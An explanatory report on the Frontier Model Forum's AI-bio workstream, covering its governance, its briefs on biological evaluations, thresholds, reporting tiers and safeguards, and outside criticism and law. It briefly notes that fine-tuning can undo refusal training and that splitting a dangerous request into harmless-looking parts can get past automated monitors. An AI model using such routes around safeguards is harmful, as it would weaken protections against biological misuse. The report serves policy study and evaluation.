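# Outside assessments and criticism of the Frontier Model Forum's AI-bio workstream

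## What is the AI-bio workstream, and who has assessed it?

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit industry body that works on the safety and security of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023. Its AI-bio workstream deals mainly with the risk that such a model could help someone make and release a pathogen or toxin. The workstream publishes short guidance papers, called issue briefs, on how developers might test their models for that ability, what level of ability should trigger further checks, and which safeguards could prevent misuse. The briefs are not binding, but they matter because the companies that fund the Forum also build many of these models.

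### Members, money and control

In May 2024 the Frontier Model Forum announced that Amazon and Meta were joining its four founders. Its *Membership* page listed those six companies in June 2025, and the same six made up the board in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (December 2025). When the Forum writes of "industry consensus," it means agreement among these six American companies.

To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating those risks, and have review processes that could delay or halt a release. Members promise to take part in the Forum's activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

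The Frontier Model Forum is funded by fees from its member companies, according to its *Our mission* page. The sums are small for companies of this size. Operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and programmes took between 55% and 61% of spending. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) body, the US tax category for trade associations and business leagues (charities usually fall under 501(c)(3)). It says it does not lobby, but it answers government requests for comment, and its list of publications includes testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026.

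Chris Meserole runs the Forum as executive director, and an operating board of company representatives oversees him. Four of the six board members listed in December 2025 held posts in policy or in public or global affairs, and none had a title that mentioned biology. In *Our purpose*, its 2023 launch text, the Forum promised an Advisory Board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the current governance page doesn't mention one. The Forum may still get outside advice, and its AI-bio workstream certainly consults outside scientists. But according to the published information, nobody from outside the member companies has a formal say in how the Forum is run.

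### The workstream and its briefs

AI-bio is one of five workstreams on the Frontier Model Forum's site. The other four cover cyberattacks, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks in which companies set out how they will handle severe risks. According to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the aim is to develop "shared understandings" of how AI might contribute to biological threats, how to evaluate models and how to reduce the risk, along with common approaches to thresholds. A threshold is the level of capability at which a developer promises further assessment or stronger safeguards. To pursue this aim, the Forum has convened a bi-monthly working group of biosafety experts from inside and outside its member companies.

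The workstream's early thinking reached the public in December 2024, in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF US AISI Chem Bio RFI Response* (2024), a comment to the US AI Safety Institute, then the American government's office for testing advanced models. Five briefs on biology have followed, with these dates in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list:

- *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (20 December 2024) sorts biological tests of AI models by method and by what they measure.
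- *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (18 March 2025) divides test results into those fit for the public, those for trusted experts only and those that should stay private.
- *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (12 May 2025) describes what the Frontier Model Forum calls an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold for biological capability.
- *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (30 July 2025) catalogues safeguards, from filtering training data to screening orders for synthetic DNA, and gives the limitations of each.
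- *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (31 July 2026) considers what may happen when AI systems that act on their own operate specialised biological software.

As of September 2026, the list had no later brief on biology. A brief of 7 July 2026 on testing models in several languages does cover biological risks, together with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

A full year passed between the fourth and fifth briefs in the series, a long time in a field where developers release new models every few months. Four of the five titles contain the word "preliminary", and in the mitigations brief the Frontier Model Forum says that its list of safeguards is not meant to be prescriptive and makes no claim about which combination works best. Critics would be right that the briefs don't set firm rules, but the Forum never presented them as rules. It is fairer to ask whether the industry needed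 something firmer by now.

The Forum's use of "biosafety" can also mislead. Specialists usually use the word for protection against accidents and "biosecurity" for protection against deliberate misuse, but the Forum often writes "biosafety" for both. The difference matters in practice. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, an August 2026 report from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that assessments of AI-related biological risk have so far concentrated on intentional misuse and that accidents deserve more attention. The report addresses the field as a whole, but the mitigations brief fits the pattern because the Forum limited it to severe, large-scale misuse.

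### How the Forum classifies biological tests

Most of the dispute over AI and biology is about uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than they would with other resources. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, defines it as the difference between the outcome with the system's help and the outcome with only internet searches, textbooks and prior knowledge. For example, if 30 of 100 people finished a laboratory task with the internet alone and 40 of 100 finished it with the internet and a model, the uplift would be ten percentage points, or a third more successes. Uplift also depends on the user. A model can provide uplift by giving a trained virologist a new technique or by making a beginner competent, but the two cases call for different tests.

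In its December 2024 brief the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three methods of testing:

- A **benchmark** is a fixed set of questions or tasks that each model faces in the same form, usually with automatic grading, so that scores are comparable between models.
- In **red-teaming**, people (usually experts) play the attacker. They question a particular model, change their approach as the answers come in, and look for harmful abilities or for ways round its safeguards.
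- A **controlled study** compares people who have access to a model with people who have only other resources such as internet search, usually after random assignment to the two groups. When the purpose is to measure uplift, the usual name is an uplift trial. The participants may work at a computer or in a "wet lab", where they handle real biological materials.

Benchmarks and red-teaming test the model itself, while an uplift trial measures what people manage to do with it. A model may answer hard virology questions correctly and still give a novice little practical help, if the novice cannot tell which question to ask or lacks the manual skill to act on the answer. A model with a middling benchmark score may also be very good at talking a beginner through a mistake. A high benchmark score is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a trial in which novices succeed, though it is far cheaper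 to obtain.

The brief also sorts tests into four domains by what they measure. Scientific knowledge covers general biological facts and concepts. Scientific reasoning covers multi-step research tasks such as reviewing literature or interpreting a figure. Hazardous biological knowledge covers detailed information needed at any of six steps towards a weapon: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. Automated processes covers whether a model can carry out such steps itself. A test in any domain may also serve as a safeguard evaluation if it takes place after the developer has added protections. Most other tests use a fully trained model that has no protections yet, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

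An appendix to the brief lists 18 public documents that report or mention biological tests. Twelve involve benchmarks, six involve red-teaming and six involve controlled studies, with some involving more than one method. Half of the 18 come from companies that belong to the Forum. The Forum describes the list as incomplete, but it gives a fair idea of how much of the public evidence in 2024 came from developers testing their own products. The Forum next planned to map specific threats onto the classification to find gaps in existing tests. No later title on its publications list announces such a mapping, though the Forum may have done the work privately.

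The Frontier Model Forum cites two risks to explain the workstream's privacy. An information hazard is the risk that publishing true information will help someone do harm. The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* pairs it with the "attention hazard", the risk that a report on possible misuse will draw attention to that possibility. The Forum promises on the workstream's page to publish material only after domain experts have reviewed it. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with less to assess.

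### Grants for research in biology

The Forum also pays for research, chiefly through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme started in late 2023. The Forum's four founding companies contributed, as did the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The Forum took over the fund after the Meridian Institute, the independent non-profit that had managed it, announced in June 2025 that the institute would close. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work that included biological evaluations. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work that included biosecurity.

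Two of the grants produced benchmarks, which the Forum described in its June 2025 *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. The Virology Capabilities Test, built by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions that combine text with original micrographs and photographs. The questions, which experts validated, test the troubleshooting a virologist does when an experiment goes wrong. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain the dataset. The other benchmark, by the firm Nemesys Insights, has about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, arranged by the steps from plan to attack. In June 2025 the Forum wrote that the dataset and papers were forthcoming, pending a review for information hazards, and in December it used the same words. A separate grant, shared with the pandemic-prevention group Sentinel Bio, went to a large wet-lab uplift trial with novices.

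These grants are probably the part of the Forum's biological work that outsiders can judge most directly, because other people can run and criticise a benchmark. They also create ties between the Forum and the specialists best placed to assess it. SecureBio reported in its *2025 in Review* that it had received multiple grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", evidently a slip for the Frontier Model Forum, and that it licenses evaluations to several frontier developers. It also has government contracts. Readers should know about such connections when an evaluator comments on its funders, though they are hard to avoid in so small a field and do not show that SecureBio's work is biased.

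### Who has assessed the work, and what exactly they assessed

As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a review devoted to the AI-bio workstream. The lack of a review does not imply approval. The workstream's papers are short and non-binding, so they give a reviewer little to test, and some of the people qualified to review them took part in the discussions behind them. Any judgment of the workstream therefore has to draw on commentary written for other purposes, much of which concerns the Forum as a whole, its member companies or the AI industry in general.

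The closest thing to an assessment of the workstream itself is other researchers' use of its briefs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations when a developer releases a model, lists the briefs on evaluation types, reporting tiers and thresholds among its references. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of frontier models, cites the December 2024 classification. This is mildly favourable evidence, because people doing related work found the briefs worth consulting within months of publication. But a citation can mean agreement, disagreement or mere thoroughness, and it does not show whether any company tests its models differently because of the briefs. The Frontier Model Forum also uses outside research. Its July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, relies on studies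 by GovAI and the research organisations RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

Most commentary relevant to the Forum as a whole is about whether an industry should supervise itself. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that AI biosecurity needs more than voluntary safeguards and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. He is writing about the industry in general, but his argument applies to the Forum because everything in its briefs is voluntary. Some members may want a body with a different role. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) cites a report that three of the founders plan to launch a separate self-regulatory organisation, which would set standards for testing before release and certify outside auditors.

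The member companies' own tests have drawn the most criticism. The Belfer Center describes the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as varying and voluntary, and finds conflicting information about how well their guardrails work. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for when models should refuse biological requests, notes that most frontier companies now run proprietary biosecurity evaluations and that existing benchmarks are often small or narrow. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds biological evaluations hard to compare across developers because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

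Findings like these don't always count against the workstream. If a company runs a weak test that no brief recommended, the company is at fault. GovAI's complaint bears more directly on the Forum, although it concerns developers generally, not just members. The workstream exists to build common approaches, and its first brief gave developers a shared vocabulary for classifying their tests. Nearly two years later, developers' results were still hard to compare. The classification may be sound, but so far it has not been enough to solve that problem.

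## Can AI companies set biosecurity standards for themselves?

The Forum's briefs are not binding, so each member company decides for itself whether its models meet guidance it helped write, and the Forum has announced no penalty for falling short. Critics have argued since 2023 that no industry should supervise itself this way. Their argument would hold even if everyone involved were honest and competent, because a company that judges its own model dangerous may have to delay a product or pay for new safeguards while its competitors carry on.

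### Criticism of the Forum since its launch

The first critics were responding to the press release in which the four founders announced the Forum in July 2023. The Forum had not yet published guidance on biology or anything else, so these criticisms concern its design rather than the AI-bio workstream.

Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, called the Forum "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules through fines or prosecutions. She welcomed the talks between companies but pointed out that all of them had a financial incentive to keep releasing products. PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'*, relaying a Financial Times report, said that sceptics saw the Forum as a way to avoid stronger regulation. Zakrzewski and Tiku, in *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up*, reported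 a similar complaint from consumer advocates about the technology industry's self-regulatory initiatives in general, which the advocates said distract policymakers and derail legislation.

In ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has 'almost zero' chance of achieving goals*, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, saw "practically zero" chance that "a group of diehard competitors" would find a common solution and get it adopted everywhere. Kate Devlin of King's College London told ITPro that the Forum was welcome "in principle", but she warned against conflicts of interest.

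Litan was partly right. By May 2025 the competitors had adopted similar biological thresholds, but they still applied them differently, and developers outside the Forum had no part in the agreement. The fear that the Forum would derail legislation seems weaker, since the European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on advanced models since its launch. Congress has not, though it is hard to blame the Forum for that. But individual Forum members did object to a stricter California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Meta and OpenAI publicly opposed it, and Google, Microsoft and Anthropic asked for substantial changes, according to the Belfer Center.

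People who work on AI safety have since asked more practical questions about how many full-time staff the Forum has, whom they answer to, and whether the AI Safety Fund would have existed without it. The Forum's annual report includes accounts and a list of board members, which partly answer these questions, but it gives no headcount. The size of the staff matters because a small organisation can write good guidance but would struggle to check whether six large companies follow it.

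Three of the founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, seem to accept that the industry needs something firmer. They have modelled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under a federal agency's supervision. Stan reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight for their own body too, but that the plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. That first plan counts against the view that the companies only want to keep government out, but they now intend to go ahead with an industry body that has no public supervisor. Nobody has yet set out what enforcement powers it would have.

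### One threshold, several versions

The workstream's May 2025 thresholds brief is the best place to test the criticism because it deals with the most important decision, which is when a model has become dangerous enough to need more scrutiny. The Frontier Model Forum compares its six members' safety frameworks in the brief and finds that they all centre on whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift".

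Crossing this threshold doesn't mean an attack has become likely, since a novice with good instructions would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials. The Forum prefers this kind of threshold to one based on computing power, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, and to a direct estimate of the probability of harm, which nobody can yet make reliably.

The agreement is useful. Companies that agree on whom to worry about, and that the comparison should be with other resources, can at least argue about the same thing. However, the appendix to the brief reprints each company's wording, and the versions differ in ways that could change a decision. Here are three of them as they stood in May 2025 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear):

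| Company | Who receives the help | Compared with what | What the help must make possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic STEM background, funding and up to a year | Online resources of 2023 | Obtaining, producing or deploying a CBRN weapon |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
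| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | Other publicly available research or tools | Reliably producing and deploying a CBRN weapon |

The baseline year alone could lead OpenAI and Anthropic to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose that 100 people with a basic technical background attempt a laboratory task that stands in for part of the work of making a weapon. Ten succeed with the tools of 2021, 18 with the online resources of 2023, and 27 with a new model. The model nearly triples the number of successes relative to OpenAI's 2021 baseline, but raises it by half relative to Anthropic's 2023 baseline. If both companies regarded a doubling as significant, the result would cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. These numbers are invented, and neither company mentions a doubling in its threshold, so each could choose a different figure or none.

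The differences in the last column also matter, because a model that helped novices produce a pathogen but not release it could cross Anthropic's threshold, which uses "or", and stay below Amazon's, which uses "and". The companies also define "non-expert" differently. OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a basic technical background, while Microsoft classes a person with a STEM education as medium-skilled and has a separate, higher level for help to low-skilled people.

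There are good reasons to disagree about which baseline to use. If each new model is compared with whatever is publicly available at the time, including last year's models, every increase in help looks small even as the total keeps growing. Using a fixed year as the baseline prevents this but becomes less realistic as time passes. The Frontier Model Forum describes both problems and leaves the choice open.

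Every member's threshold uses the word "significant" or a near equivalent such as "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum openly acknowledges that developers must use their own judgment about how much uplift is too much. It adds that this subjectivity may make results harder to compare across companies, and suggests that a shared definition might be useful. The workstream's two later briefs covered other subjects, safeguards and AI agents.

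Some of this vagueness is justified. The Forum recommends that companies base their decisions on several kinds of evidence, because a single test will rarely settle the matter, and a numerical cut-off for one laboratory task could give a false impression of precision. But the choice of a baseline year is more a convention than a scientific question. Six companies that meet regularly could agree on one, or each report results against both years. The critics are right that, on this point, the members agreed on shared wording but left each company to decide what it means.

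Companies are also free to choose which safeguards to apply once a model crosses the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) marks only two techniques as common to all six members' frameworks: refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, and automated monitoring, in which software checks what users ask and what the model answers. Both have known weaknesses. Further training on a small amount of harmful material can undo the refusals, and a user can get past a monitor by splitting a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts.

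The Forum declines to recommend any combination of safeguards, for the honest reason that researchers are still working out how to measure how well safeguards resist new kinds of attack. But without a recommendation, a company could hardly fail to follow the guidance, whichever safeguards it chose.

### Biosecurity experts who want binding measures

Doni Bloomfield and colleagues argued for government rules on advanced biological models in the journal *Science* in 2024, before the Frontier Model Forum published its thresholds brief. The Forum cites their article in the brief, but only to support its account of when help to low-skilled people becomes dangerous, and takes no position there on government rules.

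Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, draws on his own experience with thresholds. In 2023 the H5N1 influenza virus infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked Panjabi whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi said no, because his team had agreed beforehand that the alarm signal would be sustained transmission between people, and the data didn't show it. He thinks an agreed threshold stops officials from dismissing a real emergency or escalating a false one.

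He wants the same discipline for AI, with an action attached to each trigger:

- If someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that once needed an expert's judgment, independent evaluators should be testing models before release.
- If someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA manufacturer, or runs one through an automated laboratory, biological design tools should carry watermarks that let investigators trace it.
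- If AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, DNA manufacturers and automated laboratories should screen more of what they handle.

The first trigger is close to the Forum's own threshold, but Panjabi adds an outside judge and a fixed consequence. His version shares a weakness with the Forum's, because "substantially" is no easier to measure than "significantly". Loose terms already make public statements hard to compare. Panjabi reports Bill Gates's warning that AI crossed several thresholds in 2026, including one for biological attack. In August, Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on the subject, told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. Gates and Guerra may disagree, or they may have different thresholds in mind.

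Panjabi directly criticizes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026, rather than the Forum. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, four of which are among the Forum's six members. The accord calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Panjabi argues that the accord still lets the companies decide what the safeguards should look like and when a risk is serious enough to act on. The Forum's briefs leave the same two decisions to its members.

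The Belfer Center's August 2026 report cites one of the Forum's papers, mentions the Forum as an example of how voluntary commitments can spread good practice, and suggests that it could coordinate a shared scheme to give vetted users access to the most capable biological models. The report criticizes the member companies' arrangements rather than the Forum itself. The companies assess their own compliance, no government verifies their decisions about thresholds, and they face no consequences for weakening their commitments. The report's example is Anthropic, which in early 2026 replaced a promise to pause under certain conditions with reporting and plans for reducing risk.

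The Belfer Center also says that companies' good intentions may not last, because safeguards cost money and put a careful company at a disadvantage against competitors that do without them. It proposes a federal body with the power to define thresholds, require biological testing before release and fine companies that don't comply. It says outsiders should be able to reproduce and audit the tests. It would combine these duties with rewards such as tax credits, preference in government contracts and some protection from lawsuits. A body like the Forum could help design such rules but couldn't replace them, because it has no authority over a company that decides to leave.

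### The case for letting the industry go first

Regulators need terms they can write into law, and in 2023 it was mostly the companies that worked them out. Anthropic published the first framework linking capability levels to safeguards, and OpenAI followed later that year. Two years later, California began to require large developers to publish similar frameworks. This turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty, which is roughly what defenders of industry guidance would hope for. The shared threshold could become a legal requirement too if the companies made it precise enough.

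Companies also know things that governments don't. They train the models, watch how people use them and are the first to see safeguards fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025), a comment to the White House science office, presents its members' "technical and operational expertise" as the basis for its work on best practices. The Belfer Center largely agrees, and concludes that government cannot keep up with the technology unless it works closely with industry. This is a strong argument for involving companies in setting standards, but a weaker one for letting them make the final decision about their own products.

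An industry body may be better placed than a regulator to get rivals to share sensitive information. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, including those relevant to biological weapons. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), listed the agreement among the Forum's achievements in his June testimony to a House subcommittee. Outsiders can't easily judge how well it works, because its value depends on members sharing information privately.

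The Forum's other public statements are mostly supportive letters to government. In September 2024 it commended the US AI Safety Institute for its draft guidance on misuse (Frontier Model Forum, 2024). In March 2026 it thanked the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for developing voluntary guidelines on AI agents, and called best-practice guidance essential (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). These letters aren't replies to the critics, and they don't address the objection that a company shouldn't judge its own model.

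Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Frontier Model Forum's own mitigations brief describes this screening as a critical chokepoint between a digital design and a physical pathogen, and notes that some manufacturers don't do it because the law doesn't require it. A Senate bill would make screening compulsory, but according to Panjabi it has not moved since January 2026. The gaps in voluntary screening support the critics' case, because voluntary safeguards could leave similar gaps among AI developers.

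### What the law requires and what it leaves to companies

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing, evaluate risks and report serious incidents. It identifies these models partly by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. California and New York set the threshold for their own laws ten times higher, at 10^26, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining frontier model*. These thresholds don't measure what a model can do in biology, so a small model trained on biological data could fall below all of them.

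The United States has no federal equivalent. The Belfer Center found that, as of August 2026, Congress had passed no law imposing safety requirements on AI models. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release, but the review is voluntary and covers only cybersecurity. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering whether to give the White House accord legal force.

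For now, the binding American rules come from the states. California's law of September 2025 covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed the computing threshold. They must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and must set internal thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law, enacted in December 2025, requires developers to publish a safety protocol, keep detailed test results and prevent "unreasonable" risks of critical harm.

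These laws partly address the critics' concerns, because a large developer can no longer ignore the subject or keep its framework secret. But companies still make the central decision. California requires a company to have a threshold but lets the company choose it, so a developer could apparently comply by adopting either Anthropic's baseline or OpenAI's. New York's ban on unreasonable risk may eventually give the authorities more scope to challenge a company's judgment.

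These duties may not last. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws that the administration considers unduly burdensome, although states have continued to pass them. The Belfer Center would accept a single national standard if it protected the public at least as well as the California and New York laws do on testing, transparency and incident reporting. If Congress overrode those laws without replacing them, biological safety testing in the United States would again depend on what each company had promised.

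## Can outsiders check the companies' biological safety tests?

Most outsiders can judge a company's biological safety tests only from its model report, the document a developer publishes with a new model (also called a system card or model card). The workstream's March 2025 brief on reporting tiers covers how much these reports should reveal. Independent researchers have since proposed a more demanding standard and compared the companies' reports with it.

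### What the Forum would publish and withhold

The Frontier Model Forum weighs information hazards against the value of details that let other researchers repeat a test, find its flaws and decide whether to believe the result. Its answer is cautious: developers should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create a hazard. The brief has three tiers:

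- The public should learn the research question, the general field of biology, the type of test, the participants' expertise, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. Developers should report results on public benchmarks in full.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, should also see the full threat models (accounts of who might attack and how), the detailed methods and the detailed interpretation of results.
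- Only the developer and a few others who need the information, such as the evaluator or a security agency, should see specific weaknesses in a model, the training data that improved its biology, and private test sets.

These tiers are defaults, and for eight of the 18 kinds of information in the brief, the right tier may depend on the result. If a test exposes a weakness that would significantly increase biological risk, the developer shouldn't publicly name the model. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

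This makes sense as a security measure, but it means the public will tend to learn least about the most dangerous models. A report with little detail could mean that the company found something hazardous or that it tested carelessly, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

The Forum records two disagreements among the experts it consulted. One is about whether developers should publish details of elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Many experts wanted these details published, but the Forum didn't find enough consensus to put them in the public tier. It suggests that developers might publish the hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools, and share the rest only within trusted networks.

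The other disagreement is about claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Some experts argued that companies should be more transparent than usual about these claims. Their argument is a good one, because a test that a model failed gives an attacker little useful information, and the public has good reason to check a result that a company may use to justify a release. The Forum reports this argument without adopting it.

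### A more demanding standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* followed in August 2025. Its eight authors included researchers from SecureBio, GovAI, Stanford and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They took advice from 23 outside experts, some of them at AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and marked it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model scored, what they compared the score with, and what the company concluded. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The authors think outsiders can properly scrutinise a report only if it fully meets all 28.

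STREAM covers benchmarks and gives only provisional advice on uplift trials. It measures the quality of reporting, so a company could run a poor test, describe it honestly and score full marks. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model is safe.

The standard has much in common with the Forum's brief. Both allow developers to remove dangerous details, and both call for an example question. They differ mainly in how much of the method and reasoning the public should see:

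| | Frontier Model Forum | *STREAM (ChemBio)* |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | One per benchmark, with hazardous details removed | One per benchmark, with a sample answer and a note on whether it is typical |
| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks | Type of attacker, route of misuse and relevant AI abilities, in public |
| Elicitation | Effort and general principles may be public; further detail for trusted networks or private | Prompts, tools, settings and resource limits in public, unless sensitive |
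| Interpretation | Main findings and risk level in public; detailed reasoning for trusted networks | Public reasoning, including what evidence would have changed the conclusion |
| Uplift trials | Detailed methods for trusted networks or private | As much detail on the task as safety allows |

The difference over elicitation matters most, because a low score can mean either that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough. STREAM illustrates this with invented figures. In one example, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% when the testers give it extra supporting software, raise its resource limits and keep the best of five answers. In another, a company treats any score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested. A company that applied this cut-off to the first model could call it reassuringly weak based on the lower score,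 or in need of further tests based on the higher one. A reader who saw only the 47.3% wouldn't know that the conclusion depended on how the model was tested.

The Forum worries that describing such enhancements could help people misuse models. That concern is fair for some details, for example the data for fine-tuning a model on hazardous material, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of attempts a model had at each question.

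For details that are too sensitive to publish, STREAM proposes third-party attestation, in which an independent body publicly states that it has seen and checked what the company withheld. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on dangerous material to find out how capable it could become. The company gives the data and methods to a body such as the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts judge whether the company made a serious attempt. The model report then includes the institute's statement, and the company loses no marks for omitting the details.

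Attestation would fit easily into the Forum's tiers, since government agencies already belong to the trusted networks. But the brief doesn't ask for a public statement afterwards, so outsiders can't tell whether any trusted body has looked at a given test. In an August technical report, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) accepted that third-party assessments may build confidence in safety claims and add independence, though only "in appropriate contexts". According to a summary by its British counterpart, UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute has argued for a similar balance, in which evaluators explain their aims and methods clearly but withhold hazardous datasets and ways round safeguards.

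Even with attestation, the public must take something on trust. The attesting body needs expertise, enough time and the freedom to say that a test was inadequate. Its confirmation that the testing was good would be worth far more than confirmation that it had received the details.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose three of the most detailed reports of the time, so other developers would probably have scored worse. For most tests, two researchers separately scored each criterion and recorded their reasons, then all three met to settle differences. They also sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams and considered objections before finishing.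 All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies couldn't have been trying to meet it.

The paper gives a total of 23 criteria, probably because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for tests marked by people and tests marked by software. The best reporting from all three companies combined met 16 of the 23 at least partly, including eight in full, and did not meet the other seven. The reporting on any single test met a smaller share. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best result for any test in Anthropic's report was 11 of 23, and in Google DeepMind's it was 5 of 19.

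Reed and colleagues stress three of the seven criteria that nobody met: example questions, full details of elicitation, and a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain how the results would combine to raise the overall risk rating.

One of their examples shows how the choice of answer format can hide progress. OpenAI gave o3 the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's benchmark on laboratory troubleshooting, in a format where the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at this task. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested the two models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

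The example shows that a reader can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate score, and a sentence about the limits of the easier format would have helped. It doesn't show that OpenAI hid anything. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

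Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and roughly the same on the other three. This comparison somewhat overstates Gemini's relative performance, because the experts took the virology test in the harder format. Even so, comparing the model with experts is much more useful for judging possible danger than comparing it with earlier models.

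Reed and colleagues didn't compare the reports with the Forum's own guidance, which came out before all three. The Forum published its brief on 18 March 2025 and asked for one example question from each benchmark. The three reports, all from founding members of the Forum, followed on 16 April, 22 May and 27 June, and none gave an example. For instance, Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing whether they tested simple recall or complex planning.

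This is one of the few places where outsiders can check whether members follow the workstream's advice, and in this case they didn't. OpenAI had only four weeks to act on the brief, and the Forum calls its guidelines "general rather than absolute". But the request was modest, and OpenAI had shown it could do this by publishing a redacted example in earlier research. On elicitation, the companies gave less detail than STREAM calls for but stayed within what the Forum's brief allows, so that criticism applies to the guidance as well as to the companies.

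### What had changed by 2026

Three reports from one spring can't describe the industry today, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) supports that impression. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine AI companies up to 3 June 2026 and had seven experts grade them. Four of the nine belong to the Forum: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind) and Meta. The index doesn't cover Amazon or Microsoft.

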